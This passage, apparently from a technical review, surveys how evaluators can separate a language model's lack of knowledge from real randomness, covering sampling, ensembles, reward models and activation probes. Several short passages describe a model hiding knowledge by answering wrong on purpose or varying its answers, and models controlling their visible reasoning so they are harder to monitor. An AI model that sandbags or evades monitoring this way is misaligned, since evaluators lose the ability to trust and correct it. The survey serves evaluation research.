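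Proper scoring rules avoid this problem for ordinary credences because those can be compared with outcomes. But the training data contain only heads and tails, never the true probability of heads, and Bengs and colleagues argue that there is no objectively correct amount of epistemic uncertainty to score against. A developer can restore the spread by penalising departures from some starting belief, as Bayesian statistics does, but the size of the spread then depends partly on the starting belief chosen. Asking the predictor about pairs of answers provides more to check during training, as a later section explains.

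### Sampling a language model's answers

Disagreement is harder to measure between language models than between image classifiers, which choose from a fixed list of labels, because a language model can word the same answer in many ways. Training several large models to compare is also very expensive. Grünefeld, Højer and colleagues (2026) add in *Tracing Uncertainty in Language Model "Reasoning"* that there is no practical way to estimate the mutual information for models of this size. Most researchers therefore ask one model the same question several times and look at how much its answers vary.

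Semantic entropy is a well-known version of this method. A program samples perhaps ten answers and groups those with the same meaning, so that "Paris" and "The capital is Paris" count as one answer. To group them, it usually has another model check whether two answers imply each other. It then calculates the entropy of the groups, which is zero if all ten answers mean the same thing and one bit if they split evenly between two meanings.

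An evaluator could use this to sort the hundred questions without being able to read them, because a model that answers candidly will give the same answer every time on the fifty facts and a mixture of answers on the coin tosses. But a model hiding its knowledge could vary its answers on purpose, and an evaluation simulator would vary them anyway.

Consistency also shows only that a model has settled on an answer, which may be wrong. A model that has learned the wrong date for a battle may repeat it ten times out of ten. If the answers vary, the score doesn't show whether the model lacks a fact that others know, faces a question that nobody can answer, or has several good answers to choose from.

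### Questions with several right answers

Tomov, Fuchsgruber and colleagues (2025) explain in *The Illusion of Certainty* why sampling looks so successful on ordinary tests. Most of these tests consist of questions with exactly one right answer. If a model splits its probability evenly between two answers, it gives the right one at most 50%, so it must be missing some knowledge. A wide spread on such questions is therefore a sure sign of ignorance. If the model is accurate overall, a narrow spread usually goes with knowledge, though not always.

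With several acceptable answers, the guarantee no longer holds. Any forecast a model makes could be exactly right or badly wrong, so no calculation on the forecast alone can distinguish knowledge from ignorance. Ensembles have the same problem. If a safety course asks for one component of the fire triangle (heat, fuel or oxygen) and three models are each certain of a different one, the formula gives the highest possible epistemic uncertainty. But if the three answers are equally good, the average of the forecasts is exactly right.

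To test this, Tomov and colleagues needed questions whose correct distribution of answers they knew. They took 468 questions from one existing set and 2,553 from another, and counted how often English Wikipedia linked each answer to the subject. For the fire triangle, they counted 31 mentions of heat, 32 of fuel and 25 of oxygen, so they took 35%, 36% and 29% as the true distribution. They defined a model's epistemic error as the distance between its distribution and the one derived from Wikipedia.

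They then measured how often each uncertainty score correctly ranked two questions by epistemic error, where 0.5 is chance. An ensemble of three language models scored 0.85 to 0.87 on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions with single answers, but only about 0.50 on the smaller of the new sets and 0.58 to 0.60 on the larger. Semantic entropy scored 0.73 to 0.91 on TriviaQA, 0.52 to 0.59 on the smaller new set, and slightly higher on the larger one.

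The experiment's weak point is that it defines the truth by Wikipedia's word counts, which don't make fuel a better answer than oxygen. A model that always answers "heat" is right every time, but the measure classes it as ignorant because it never mentions fuel or oxygen. An evaluator who wants one correct answer would disagree with that classification. The mathematical argument doesn't depend on the word counts, but the near-chance scores partly do.

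*Why Don't You Know?* (2026) avoids the difficulty by accepting any valid answer as correct. Its dataset has 539 questions, each in three versions. One version has a single answer, another asks for any one of several, such as one of the two main factions in the English Civil War, and a third leaves out so much context that the model should ask what the user means. The paper tests sixteen uncertainty methods on five models, using a measure where 0 means no better than rejecting answers at random and 1 means perfect rejection of wrong answers.

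Every method did worse, on average, when there was more than one source of uncertainty. Semantic entropy scored 0.589 on single-answer questions, 0.429 when several answers were valid, and 0.444 when single-answer and ambiguous questions were mixed. Asking models to state their confidence scored higher than semantic entropy on single-answer questions, at 0.611, but only 0.262 when several answers were valid. The main tests used models without extended reasoning, though a smaller test of GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.6 showed the same decline.

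The methods failed in opposite ways on the two kinds of question. When several answers were valid, models varied their answers, which made them look ignorant. When the question was ambiguous, they nearly always picked one interpretation and kept to it, which made them look confident. An evaluator who relied on these scores would therefore press a model that had already given a good answer, and accept an answer from a model that had only guessed what the question meant.

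Uncertainty scores become more useful if something else identifies the ambiguous questions first. Staliūnaitė, Bishop and Vlachos (2026), in *The Role of Ambiguity in Error Prediction via Uncertainty Quantification*, found that six uncertainty scores predicted errors better on unambiguous questions. Giving the error predictor ambiguity labels improved the results, by more than ten points out of a hundred for some scores. But the uncertainty scores couldn't supply those labels themselves. On a set of naturally ambiguous questions, semantic entropy scored only 0.54 at separating ambiguous from unambiguous questions, where 0.5 is chance.

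### Asking what the question means

In 2024, Hou and colleagues proposed a direct test for ambiguity. A language model writes several clarified versions of a question, and the model under test answers each one. If the answers change with the clarification, the question was ambiguous. Hou and colleagues again calculate a mutual information, this time between the answer and the clarification, but they classify it as aleatoric uncertainty. They classify whatever uncertainty remains after clarification as epistemic.

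A model that knows the areas will answer the earlier question of whether Georgia is larger than Ireland differently for each reading of "Georgia", so if the two readings are equally likely, the method correctly reports one bit of ambiguity. A model that doesn't know the areas might guess yes both times, and the method would then report no ambiguity. Nahum, Nayman and colleagues (2026) call this suppression in *From Answers to Interpretations*. They also describe inflation, where a model gives different answers to two clarifications that mean the same thing, which makes a clear question look ambiguous.

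They group the clarifications by meaning and measure how many distinct readings there are, without asking for any answers. Across three benchmarks, this method scored an average of 63.34 out of 100 at detecting ambiguity, compared with 60.85 for the best methods that use answers, and it needed between 4 and 26 times fewer output tokens. Both scores are still fairly close to the 50 that guessing would achieve.

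Hou's method, which clarifies the question, doesn't identify chance either. "Will this coin land heads next Tuesday?" has only one reading, so the method would attribute the full bit of uncertainty to the model's lack of knowledge. An ensemble of sensible predictors would classify the same bit as aleatoric. The labels differ because Hou's method varies the question and the ensemble varies the predictor, so they don't show that the methods disagree about the coin.

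### Comparing models from different developers

The spread of a single model's answers can't reveal an error that the model makes every time, but another model may not share the error. *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification* (Hamidieh, Thost and colleagues, 2026) used five fairly small models from different developers. For each question, it measured how similar one model's answers were to each other and to the other models' answers, and treated the difference between the two similarities as epistemic uncertainty. A model gets a high uncertainty score if it always gives the same answer but the other models answer differently.

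The score picked out confident mistakes. Among the 5% of answers on which a model was most consistent with itself, other models disagreed noticeably more with the wrong answers than with the right ones. Adding the score to ordinary self-consistency also improved error detection across ten tasks, with the same total number of samples. It helped most on tasks with a single correct answer, such as factual questions and translation.

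Disagreement between capable models is a fairly good reason to investigate a factual answer, but agreement is much weaker evidence that an answer is right, because models often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that two models often chose the same answer when both were wrong, and that this was more common among more accurate models. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a multiple-choice question wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time.

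The Colombian test also shows that knowledge held by some models in a group can be lost in a majority vote. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one of the fifteen models gave the right answer, but the majority answer was right on only 84.3%. The best single model scored 90.5%, so an evaluator would have done better using that model than the majority answer, though identifying it requires a set of questions with known answers. The 98.4% figure overstates the group's knowledge, because the test was multiple-choice and some of the right answers must have been lucky guesses.

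Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, work out how often two models will accept the same false claim. If they accept false claims at rates *p*₁ and *p*₂, and their errors have a correlation of ρ, both will accept a false claim with probability

*p*₁*p*₂ + ρ√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)*p*₂(1 − *p*₂)).

If two models each accept 20% of false claims and their errors are independent, both will accept 4% of false claims. A correlation of 0.3 between their errors raises that to 8.8%. Choosing models from different developers lowers the correlation but doesn't remove the 4% overlap expected by chance. In tests on fifteen models, pairing models from different families reduced the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26 with one kind of probe, but the share of false claims that both accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another kind of probe, that share rose slightly.

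Their paper also offers a way to find some shared errors when nobody knows the answers. An evaluator can ask each model whether sixty-one is smaller than seventy-two, and separately whether it is larger. A model that answers yes to both must be wrong about one of them, and if two models do so, they share an error. In the models' text answers, up to 37% of the claims that both accepted were false, and contradictions of this kind proved that at least 11% were. The method misses falsehoods that both models accept consistently, because their answers contain no contradiction. Gorbett and colleagues note that the most consistent models tend to fail in this way.

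Correlated errors are weaker evidence of shared ignorance in forecasting. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports that the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini had an average correlation of 0.77 over 568 forecasting questions, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 for typical members of a human crowd, and treats the three models as practically a single forecaster. However, some of that correlation could come from chance in the events. If three perfect forecasters all give a 60% chance of rain and it rains, all three are off by 40 points. Their errors will be perfectly correlated even though they have nothing left to learn. We therefore can't tell from the 0.77 figure alone how much of the correlation comes from shared ignorance.

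### When graders disagree

Groups of human graders often judge AI systems. Suppose that five graders prefer one summary of a news article and five prefer another. Some may not know enough about the subject to notice a false statement in one of the summaries. Some may have skimmed. Others may have read both carefully but want different things, such as brevity or detail. Any of these causes could produce an even split, but graders who lack knowledge need information, those who skimmed need more time, and those who want different things may never agree.

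Developers commonly use such votes to train a reward model, which predicts how much graders will like an answer and supplies the reward when they train a language model. As *RewardUQ* (2026) describes, the usual approach assumes that every answer has one fixed reward and that graders report their preferences with some random noise. The predicted probability that a grader prefers A to B is

1 / (1 + *e*^−(reward of A − reward of B)).

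A reward model treats a 60% to 40% vote for answer A as a sign that A is slightly better. That is reasonable if graders were careless or the answers were close. But if 60% of people strongly want a detailed answer and 40% strongly want a short one, the model would wrongly treat the two answers as almost equally good for everybody.

In *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, Gleave and Irving (2022) tried using disagreement within an ensemble to find where reward models lack knowledge. They made several copies of one pre-trained language model, gave each a new random final layer, and trained them on different samples of human comparisons between summaries. They then selected the comparisons the models disagreed about most for further training. This worked no better than selecting comparisons at random, which suggests that the disagreement did not reliably show where the models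 lacked knowledge.

The choice of comparisons might have been at fault rather than the measure of uncertainty, so Gleave and Irving ran a second test. They trained a reward model on all the human data and used it as an artificial grader whose exact probabilities they knew, which let them compare the ensemble's disagreement with its actual errors. The rank correlation between the two was 0.36 at best, although the ensemble's average forecasts were well calibrated. Gleave and Irving suspected that the ensemble's members were too alike because they all came from the same pre-trained model and so had the same gaps in knowledge.

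More recent work considers disagreement among annotators as well as between networks. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) trains reward models on how annotators split as well as on the majority's choice, using four datasets with several annotations for each comparison. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) combines the spread across an ensemble, which it labels epistemic, with the spread across human annotators, which it labels aleatoric, and makes an AI system more cautious when either is high.

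Caution may well be sensible whether annotators or networks disagree, but treating the first kind of disagreement as irreducible and the second as a sign of missing knowledge assumes what an evaluator needs to find out. Disagreement among annotators is reducible if a missing fact caused it. Networks that share a gap in knowledge won't disagree about it. Recording every annotator's vote preserves information that a majority label discards, but knowing that 60% chose one label doesn't explain why the other 40% chose differently.

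An evaluator can learn more by having graders vote again under different conditions. If graders reverse their own verdicts on a second reading, they were probably careless or close to indifferent. If they converge after seeing a reliable source, they lacked a fact. If they still disagree after both tests, the disagreement is more likely to be about values or what the question meant. The second test requires a reliable source, however, and when only the model has the information, the evaluator has to get it from the model.

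## Reading what a model knows from its internal state

An evaluator who doubts a model's answer may be able to examine how the model produced it. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer. However, *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), based on the UK AI Security Institute's tests of leading models, reports that models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning. They have also become better at controlling what their reasoning shows, so it reveals less about how they reach their answers.

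An evaluator with access to a model's weights can look instead at its activations, the numbers it computes in each layer as it processes a text. A probe is a small classifier trained to predict a property from these numbers. The simplest kind, a linear probe, multiplies each activation by a weight, adds up the results and turns the sum into a probability. The earlier argument from cryptography doesn't rule out probing, since a model that holds the seed of a pseudorandom generator has to store it somewhere.

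Some researchers train a probe on a weak model to predict which of the weak model's uncertainties a stronger model would resolve. Others look for a model's beliefs in its internal state without training on checked answers.

### Predicting what a larger model would know

When a small language model has to judge a larger one, it would help to know in advance which of the small model's uncertainties are knowledge gaps. In 2024, Ahdritz and colleagues tested whether the small model's activations contain this information. Their main experiments used Meta's LLaMA models, with 7 billion parameters for the small model and 30 or 65 billion for the large one.

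Both models predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in ordinary text. If the small model is uncertain and the large model is nearly certain, Ahdritz and colleagues call the small model's uncertainty epistemic. If the large model is uncertain too, they call it "aleatoric-like". They use the large model's confidence to label each case, so nobody has to decide by hand which uncertainties more knowledge would remove.

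There is an obvious shortcut, because small and large models tend to be unsure about the same tokens. A probe could do well just by reporting how uncertain the small model is. Ahdritz and colleagues prepared their data to block this:

1. They ran both models on text that neither had seen in training, such as Wikipedia articles created after the training cutoff, and calculated the entropy of every prediction.
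2. They kept only tokens for which the small model's entropy fell within a narrow band, usually 2 to 3 bits.
3. Among these, they kept tokens for which the large model's entropy was either below 0.2 bits or within 0.1 bits of the small model's, and dropped everything in between.
4. They dropped more tokens at random until both classes were equally common after any given preceding token. Otherwise a probe could learn, for example, that almost anything can follow a full stop.

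The text has to be new to the model because a model that has memorised a passage predicts every word with certainty, including words the writer could easily have chosen differently.

They then trained a linear probe on a middle layer of the small model. The table gives its AUC, the chance that it ranks a randomly chosen epistemic token above a randomly chosen aleatoric-like one.

| Method and test text | 30-billion reference | 65-billion reference |
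|---|---|---|
| Probe, Wikipedia | 0.94 | 0.93 |
| Best entropy threshold, Wikipedia | 0.54 | 0.54 |
| Probe, Stack Exchange (a question-and-answer site) | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| Probe, computer code | 0.82 | 0.79 |
| Probe, European Parliament proceedings | 0.79 | 0.81 |

The small model's entropy was almost useless within the band, as intended, but its activations were very informative. The probe was trained only on Wikipedia, so its scores on code and parliamentary debates show that it hadn't just learned patterns specific to encyclopedia text. Transfer was weaker for a smaller pair of models from another family, Pythia, where the AUC on code was only 0.67.

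These scores come from an easier task than an evaluator would face, since the data left out every token on which the large model was moderately sure. When Ahdritz and colleagues put those tokens back and drew a single boundary at one bit, the linear probe's accuracy with the 65-billion reference fell from 85% to 75%. Close to the boundary, probes were right about half the time. Real text isn't balanced between the two classes either, and on unbalanced data the method had high precision but low recall. An evaluator who relied on it would rarely press a model for an answer it couldn't give, but would often accept "I can't tell" when the model could have answered.

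It is also unclear how much the probe relies on what the model knows. The epistemic tokens were typically dates, names and technical terms, while many of the others came at points where several words would fit. A probe could classify many tokens correctly just by recognising whether a sentence calls for one particular word. That wouldn't help it tell the facts from the coin tosses in the hundred questions, because both call for a yes or no answer.

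Ahdritz and colleagues tried to make a test set that didn't depend on a larger model. They paired prompts that have one right answer, such as asking which country Stockholm is in, with reversed prompts that have many, such as asking for a place in Sweden. They abandoned the approach because the prompts weren't varied enough and the models didn't respond to them as expected. The next section covers another test from the same paper, which involves showing a model possible answers.

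### When the reference model is ignorant too

The "aleatoric-like" class contains everything that the large model is unsure about, including facts it never learned. Ahdritz and colleagues acknowledge this and recommend using the best reference model available. This is a serious problem for an evaluator of the most capable models, because there may be no better model to use as the reference.

Suppose a reference model can answer 30 of the 50 factual questions among the hundred, and the judged model can answer all 50. The labels would be epistemic for 30 questions and aleatoric-like for 70. A probe that reproduced these labels perfectly would lead the evaluator to accept "I can't tell" on 20 questions that the judged model can answer.

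The evaluator could use the judged model as its own reference, but only if the model's confidence is honest. If the model were an evaluation simulator, all hundred questions would get the aleatoric-like label. Ahdritz and colleagues avoided this problem by taking labels from models trained only to predict text, not to please an evaluator.

Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo (2026), in *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models*, use larger references and a continuous measure. If *p* is the true distribution of answers and *q* a model's forecast, the model's average logarithmic penalty is the irreducible uncertainty plus the average of

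KL(*p*‖*q*) = Σ *p*(*y*) log₂(*p*(*y*)/*q*(*y*)),

where the sum runs over the possible answers *y*. This second quantity, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the number of extra bits of surprise that come from forecasting *q* when the truth is *p*. Nobody knows *p* for ordinary text, so to estimate it in a particular context Ravanbakhsh and colleagues substitute the forecast *r* of a large reference model. For the Qwen family, the reference had 72 billion parameters.

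If the reference model gives "yes" a probability of 99% and the smaller model gives it 50%, KL(*r*‖*q*) is 0.92 bits. If both give it 50%, the divergence is zero, whether the question is about a coin toss or a fact that neither model has learned. A more precise measure therefore also fails to distinguish unpredictability from ignorance that both models share.

Ravanbakhsh and colleagues compared several ways of predicting where this divergence would be large. For the larger publicly available models, disagreement within an ensemble predicted it better than either a single model's entropy or a linear probe like the one Ahdritz and colleagues used. So the 2024 probe is no longer the best method even for its own task, at least when the evaluator can run more than one model.

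That is consistent with the previous section, though it seems more favorable to ensembles. The error of an average ensemble member has a visible part, which pooling the members' forecasts removes, and an invisible part, which remains in the pooled forecast. In the public models tested, doubling the number of parameters reduced the visible part by about 8% to 13% and the invisible part by about 15% to 20%. As models get larger, disagreement therefore captures a growing share of what they don't know. The size of that share depends on an estimate of the irreducible uncertainty, or on the choice of reference.

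The same experiments support Gleave and Irving's suspicion that the members of their ensemble were too alike because they all came from one pre-trained model. According to a curve that Ravanbakhsh and colleagues fitted, models that share the first half of their training disagree about 63% less than fully independent models would.

### Probing the model under judgement

An evaluator deciding whether to press a model needs to know whether it has the answer. More recent probes try to detect this directly. *Ignorance Is Shared, Knowledge Is Private* (2026) applies a classifier to a model's activations after the model has processed a question but before it starts to answer. The classifier separates questions the model knows from questions it got wrong in all eight attempts. Its best AUC was 0.953 for Llama-3.1-8B, 0.923 for Gemma-4-12B and 0.890 for Gemma-4-31B.

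Question length alone gave at most 0.58 and the subject's popularity at most 0.60, so the classifier wasn't relying on either. But the test left out questions that a model sometimes gets right, which are presumably the hardest to classify. Three models from two families are too few to establish a trend, but if the decline with size continued, it would be a problem for evaluators, who most need help with larger models.

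*Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) compares how well a probe and the entropy of the first token of a model's answer pick out questions that the model failed in all six attempts. The probe's AUC was 0.15 higher than entropy's in a LLaMA model and 0.11 higher in a Gemma model, while the two were practically equal in a Qwen model. Abstentions may explain some of the probe's advantage, because entropy can be low when a model is very likely to begin with "I don't know", even though it lacks the answer. The probe was worse than entropy at separating confident errors from hesitant ones, scoring 0.59 to 0.71 against entropy's 0.69 to 0.87.

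Probes for questions that nobody can answer are harder to assess because the compilers of the standard test sets took the answerable questions from existing trivia collections and wrote the unanswerable ones separately. *Knowing When Not to Answer* (2026) found that a simple classifier based on word frequencies, without a language model, separated the two groups with a score of 0.94 on each of two such sets. When trained on one set and tested on the other, it still scored 0.89 to 0.91. A probe that seems to detect unknowable questions may therefore be detecting only a style of writing. There were also signs that models represent unknowability separately, but in some of the models tested, these signs disappeared when the researchers removed word cues or examined a different layer.

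All these probes learn from questions that someone has already labeled. An evaluator can train one on questions with known answers and hope that it works on the rest. If the model deliberately answered some of the training questions wrong, those questions would be labeled "unknown", and the probe would learn to classify hidden knowledge as ignorance.

### Looking for beliefs without an answer key

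In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) proposed a way to find a model's beliefs without labels. Their method, contrast-consistent search, relies on the fact that a statement and its negation can't both be true.

It turns each question into a pair of texts, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No", and records the model's activations for each. The most noticeable difference between the two is simply that one ends in "Yes" and the other in "No". To remove it, Burns and colleagues subtract the average activation of all the "Yes" texts from each "Yes" text, and likewise for the "No" texts. A linear probe then assigns each text a probability of being true. If these are *p*⁺ for the "Yes" text and *p*⁻ for the "No" text, training looks for the probe with the lowest average of

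(*p*⁺ + *p*⁻ − 1)² + min(*p*⁺, *p*⁻)².

The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to one. A probe that output 0.5 for every text would meet this condition without distinguishing one text from another, so Burns and colleagues added the second term, which penalises the smaller of the two probabilities.

Swapping true and false leaves the formula unchanged, so the probe can sort statements into two groups but doesn't show which group is true. In their tests, Burns and colleagues tried both labelings and kept the more accurate one.

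Averaged over five models and ten sets of questions, the probe was right 71.2% of the time, compared with 67.2% for the models' own answers, corrected for their bias towards one option. A probe trained on the correct labels reached 83.7%. When the prompt began with a series of wrong answers, UnifiedQA's own accuracy fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, but the probe's accuracy didn't fall. This suggested that an evaluator might recover what a model represents as true even when its answers are false, as the vault example requires.

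### The penalty for being unsure

The second term causes trouble when a question is impossible. The table shows what different pairs of probabilities cost.

| *p*⁺ and *p*⁻ | First term | Second term | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 0, or 0 and 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.9 and 0.1 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 0.7 and 0.3 | 0 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.4 and 0.4 | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.20 |

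For a fair coin toss, the correct probabilities are 0.5 for heads and 0.5 for tails, but contrast-consistent search gives them a loss of 0.25. It gives complete confidence in either result a loss of 0. Its loss doesn't depend on how the coin lands, so it can't penalize a confident guess for being wrong. Under the Brier score, which does depend on the outcome, a completely confident guess would have an average loss of 0.5.

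The last row also shows that a probe that can't tell the two texts apart does best by giving each a probability of 0.4, although the two should add up to one. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) noticed a downward bias in the original formula and used a corrected version in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*.

On the hundred questions, the formula ranks a probe that reproduces the model's beliefs above one that reproduces the evaluator's, but unfortunately it ranks a probe that is certain about every question above both. A probe with the evaluator's beliefs would report 0.5 throughout and receive an average penalty of 0.25. A probe with the model's beliefs would receive no penalty on the facts and 0.25 on each coin toss, for an average of 0.125. A probe that was certain about every question would receive no penalty, even if its answers to the coin tosses were arbitrary.

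In practice, a linear probe can't fit each answer separately, because it uses the same weights for every question. Increasing all the weights together makes the probe more confident about every question but keeps much of the order between them. The probe might still score coin tosses closer to the middle than facts, and an evaluator could then use the relative scores and ignore the probabilities. Experiments are needed to show whether this happens.

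An evaluator could also reword the question. "Does the model's information put the chance of heads between 45% and 55%?" has a definite answer, even though "Will the coin land heads?" doesn't. A method that pushes towards confidence does no harm on the reworded question, provided it finds the right answer.

### Other features that look like truth

There is a more basic reason to doubt that such a probe finds the right answer. Farquhar and colleagues proved that any yes-or-no feature of the questions, such as whether a question mentions an animal, can achieve the lowest possible loss. If *h* is 1 for questions with the feature and 0 for the others, we can set *p*⁺ = *h* and *p*⁻ = 1 − *h*. The two always add up to one and the smaller is always zero, so both terms of the loss are zero.

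The proof doesn't show that training will find such a feature, since a linear probe may be unable to express it, so Farquhar and colleagues ran experiments. In one, they had Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, read film reviews, and added the word "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of each prompt. Many of the probes learned to identify the added word perfectly, and their accuracy at telling good reviews from bad ones fell to 50%. In another, the prompt gave the opinion of a character called Alice, and the probes learned her opinion instead of the review's. In a third, the prompt only described Alice as someone who answers wrongly whenever the subject is a company. On questions about companies, almost half the probes still followed her answers.

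Farquhar and colleagues expect later methods to have the same difficulty distinguishing what a model knows from what it represents someone else as believing. This would be especially bad for an evaluator if the beliefs were the evaluator's own. The confidence term gives some protection when the evaluator is at 50%, as the hundred questions show, but none when the evaluator is confident and mistaken, like a person fooled by the footage in the vault example.

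### Teaching on easy questions

Contrast-consistent search is a form of unsupervised elicitation, which tries to get truthful answers from a model without using any correct labels. Easy-to-hard generalisation instead trains on easy questions that people can check, in the hope that what the model or probe learns will carry over to hard ones. In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) tested both approaches under conditions more like those an evaluator would meet.

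They trained their easy-to-hard probe on statements about which of two numbers is larger. One of the unsupervised methods was bootstrapped prompting, which has a model label a set of examples, puts those labels into its next prompt, and repeats this several times. It is related to internal coherence maximisation but takes less compute. Internal coherence maximisation searches for the true-or-false labels that best predict one another without contradiction. With small training sets, fine-tuning on labels from internal coherence maximisation has matched fine-tuning on correct ones. But the method has to label every example true or false, so it has no label for a question that is neither.

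Canavan and colleagues tested whether other people's opinions would distract these methods. They took mathematics problems and added that a professor favoured a certain answer, which they chose at random. Most methods lost more than ten percentage points of accuracy. Changing the punctuation usually lowered accuracy by less than five points, and changing the tense by less than two.

An unbalanced training set might also cause problems. If every claim in it is false, every "Yes" text is false and every "No" text is true, so subtracting the averages should remove the difference in truth along with the difference in wording. On mathematics problems, contrast-consistent search unexpectedly did as well with only wrong solutions as with a balanced set, though worse with only right ones. The methods did worse at spotting malicious computer commands. When at least 99% of the training examples were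 harmless, only the easy-to-hard probe, which doesn't use those examples, exceeded an AUC of 0.75. It scored 0.87 on a 70-billion-parameter model but only 0.67 on one with 8 billion.

### Mathematics problems mixed with politics

Canavan and colleagues also tested impossible questions directly. They mixed proposed solutions to school mathematics problems, half of them right and half wrong, with political claims with no objectively correct answer, such as claims about how the law should treat the right to bear arms. Llama 3.1 70B had to judge each one without writing out any reasoning. A good method would give right solutions very high scores, wrong solutions very low scores, and political claims scores in between.

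They measured success on the mathematics by AUC. For the comparison with politics they defined relative confidence. If *G* stands for the scores on mathematics and *P* for the scores on political claims, with averages *μ*_G and *μ*_P, it is

½Var(*G*) / [½Var(*G*) + ½Var(*P*) + ¼(*μ*_G − *μ*_P)²].

The denominator is the variance of an equal mixture of the two sets, so relative confidence is the share of that variance due to differences among the mathematics scores.

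Suppose a method gives every right solution a score of 1 and every wrong one −1. If it gives every political claim 0, its relative confidence is 100%. If it gives half of them 1 and the other half −1, its relative confidence falls to 50%, because it is as sure about politics as about mathematics. The last term in the formula also penalises a method for giving the two subjects different average scores. If the method gave every political claim a 3, its relative confidence would be only 18%, even though the political scores wouldn't vary.

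Some methods reached an AUC above 0.8 on the mathematics, but every unsupervised and every easy-to-hard method had a relative confidence below 60%. If the political and mathematical scores have the same average, a relative confidence of 60% means that the political scores are spread about 82% as widely as the mathematical ones. An evaluator could therefore hardly have used the size of a score to distinguish a solved problem from a matter of opinion.

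The methods failed in different ways. Contrast-consistent search mostly learned to tell mathematics from politics, a distinction that satisfies the consistency requirement just as well as truth does. Bootstrapped prompting judged the mathematics well but was just as confident about the politics. *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan and colleagues, 2026), a shorter account of the same work, adds that bootstrapped prompting ended up marking all the politically liberal answers as correct. Neither of two possible remedies, pooling many probes and combining unsupervised training with easy labelled questions, solved the problem.

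Canavan and colleagues built two supervised ceilings to show what is possible with labels. They trained a probe on the correct mathematics labels, with a target of 0.5 for every political claim. They also showed the model worked examples in which political claims were labeled "indeterminate". The supervised probe gave the desired pattern of scores, so the activations contain enough information to produce it.

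That is weaker evidence than it sounds, because political claims look so different from mathematics that the supervised probe could have learned to output 0.5 whenever it detected politics, without representing uncertainty. Canavan and colleagues acknowledge that the mixture is unrealistic and that the sharp difference between its halves led some methods to sort examples by their source. Political claims are also only one kind of impossible question. They have no correct answer, whereas a question about a stranger's birthday does, and a method might handle the two kinds quite differently.

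The failure of bootstrapped prompting is harder to explain by the mixture. Treating opinions as facts was enough to make the method conclude that one side's opinions were correct, even without confusing politics with mathematics. An evaluator with unfamiliar questions might have no way to notice this. Canavan and colleagues warn that such failures may stay hidden, because people most need these methods for questions whose answers they can't check. Their experiments also didn't cover a model that deliberately interferes with the attempt to read it.

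## Whether seeing one answer changes the next prediction

Another way to tell ignorance from chance is to show a predictor one answer and see whether its next prediction changes. Suppose someone who knows no Swahili thinks there is a 50% chance that "kichwa" means head. If a Swahili speaker tells them that it does, they should be almost sure that a second speaker will agree. Someone who knows a coin is fair also gives heads a 50% chance, but they aren't missing a fact, so seeing the first toss shouldn't change their prediction for the second.

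Predictions of a single outcome can't distinguish an evaluator's ignorance from genuine unpredictability. In an example from *From Predictions to Decisions* (2021), two people both give a coin a one-third chance of landing tails. The first thinks the coin is biased and each toss is independent. The second thinks it has either two heads or two tails, and that two heads is twice as likely. They agree about the next toss, but the first gives ten tails in a row a 1 in 59,049 chance, while the second gives it a 1 in 3 chance.

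### The arithmetic of two answers

Suppose a source answers the same yes-or-no question twice, independently, and each answer has probability θ of being "yes". For a fixed fact, θ is 0 or 1. For a fair coin, with heads as "yes", it is 0.5. A predictor who is unsure of θ should expect two "yes" answers with a probability equal to the average of θ² over the values it considers possible. The covariance between the two answers is then

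P(both yes) − P(yes)² = average of θ² − (average of θ)²,

which is the variance of θ, or how unsure the predictor is about the source.

| What the predictor believes | P(yes) | P(both yes) | Covariance |
|---|---|---|---|
| The coin is fair | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 |
| The coin's bias could equally be anything | 0.5 | 0.33 | 0.08 |
| There is a fixed answer, but it could be either | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| The fixed answer is yes | 1 | 1 | 0 |

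A single answer with a 50% chance of "yes" has a variance of 0.25. The covariance between two answers is the epistemic part of that variance, and the rest is aleatoric. So the uncertainty is entirely aleatoric for the fair coin, one-third epistemic for the coin of unknown bias, and entirely epistemic for the unknown fact. Unlike the ensemble formula, this calculation needs only one predictor.

*Adaptive Elicitation of Latent Information Using Natural Language* (2025) extends the idea from two answers to infinitely many, and defines epistemic uncertainty as the part that would disappear after seeing them all.

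Suppose someone could answer each of the hundred questions twice, by tossing the coin twice or looking up the fact twice. An evaluator who can't read the notation should expect two "yes" answers 37.5% of the time, because the rate is 50% for the facts and 25% for the coin tosses. The covariance between the two answers is 0.125, which is half the total variance, so the evaluator would correctly classify half of the uncertainty as epistemic. But the evaluator would get the same covariance for every question, so it wouldn't show which fifty to press the model on.

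### Training a model on pairs

Bengs and colleagues showed that training on single outcomes rewards false certainty, because the data never contain the true probability of heads, θ. Pairs of answers help because a predictor's doubt about θ changes how often it predicts two answers will agree, and that prediction can be checked against the data.

Suppose the penalty is the negative base-2 logarithm of the probability given to the pair of answers that occurs. When the answers are fixed facts but the predictor has no information about them, giving 50% to "yes, yes" and 50% to "no, no" results in a penalty of one bit per pair. If the predictor wrongly treated the answers as independent with even odds, it would give each of the four possible pairs 25%, for a penalty of two bits. On real coin tosses, two bits is the best possible average, and a predictor that gave mismatched pairs 0% would have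 an infinite penalty as soon as one occurred.

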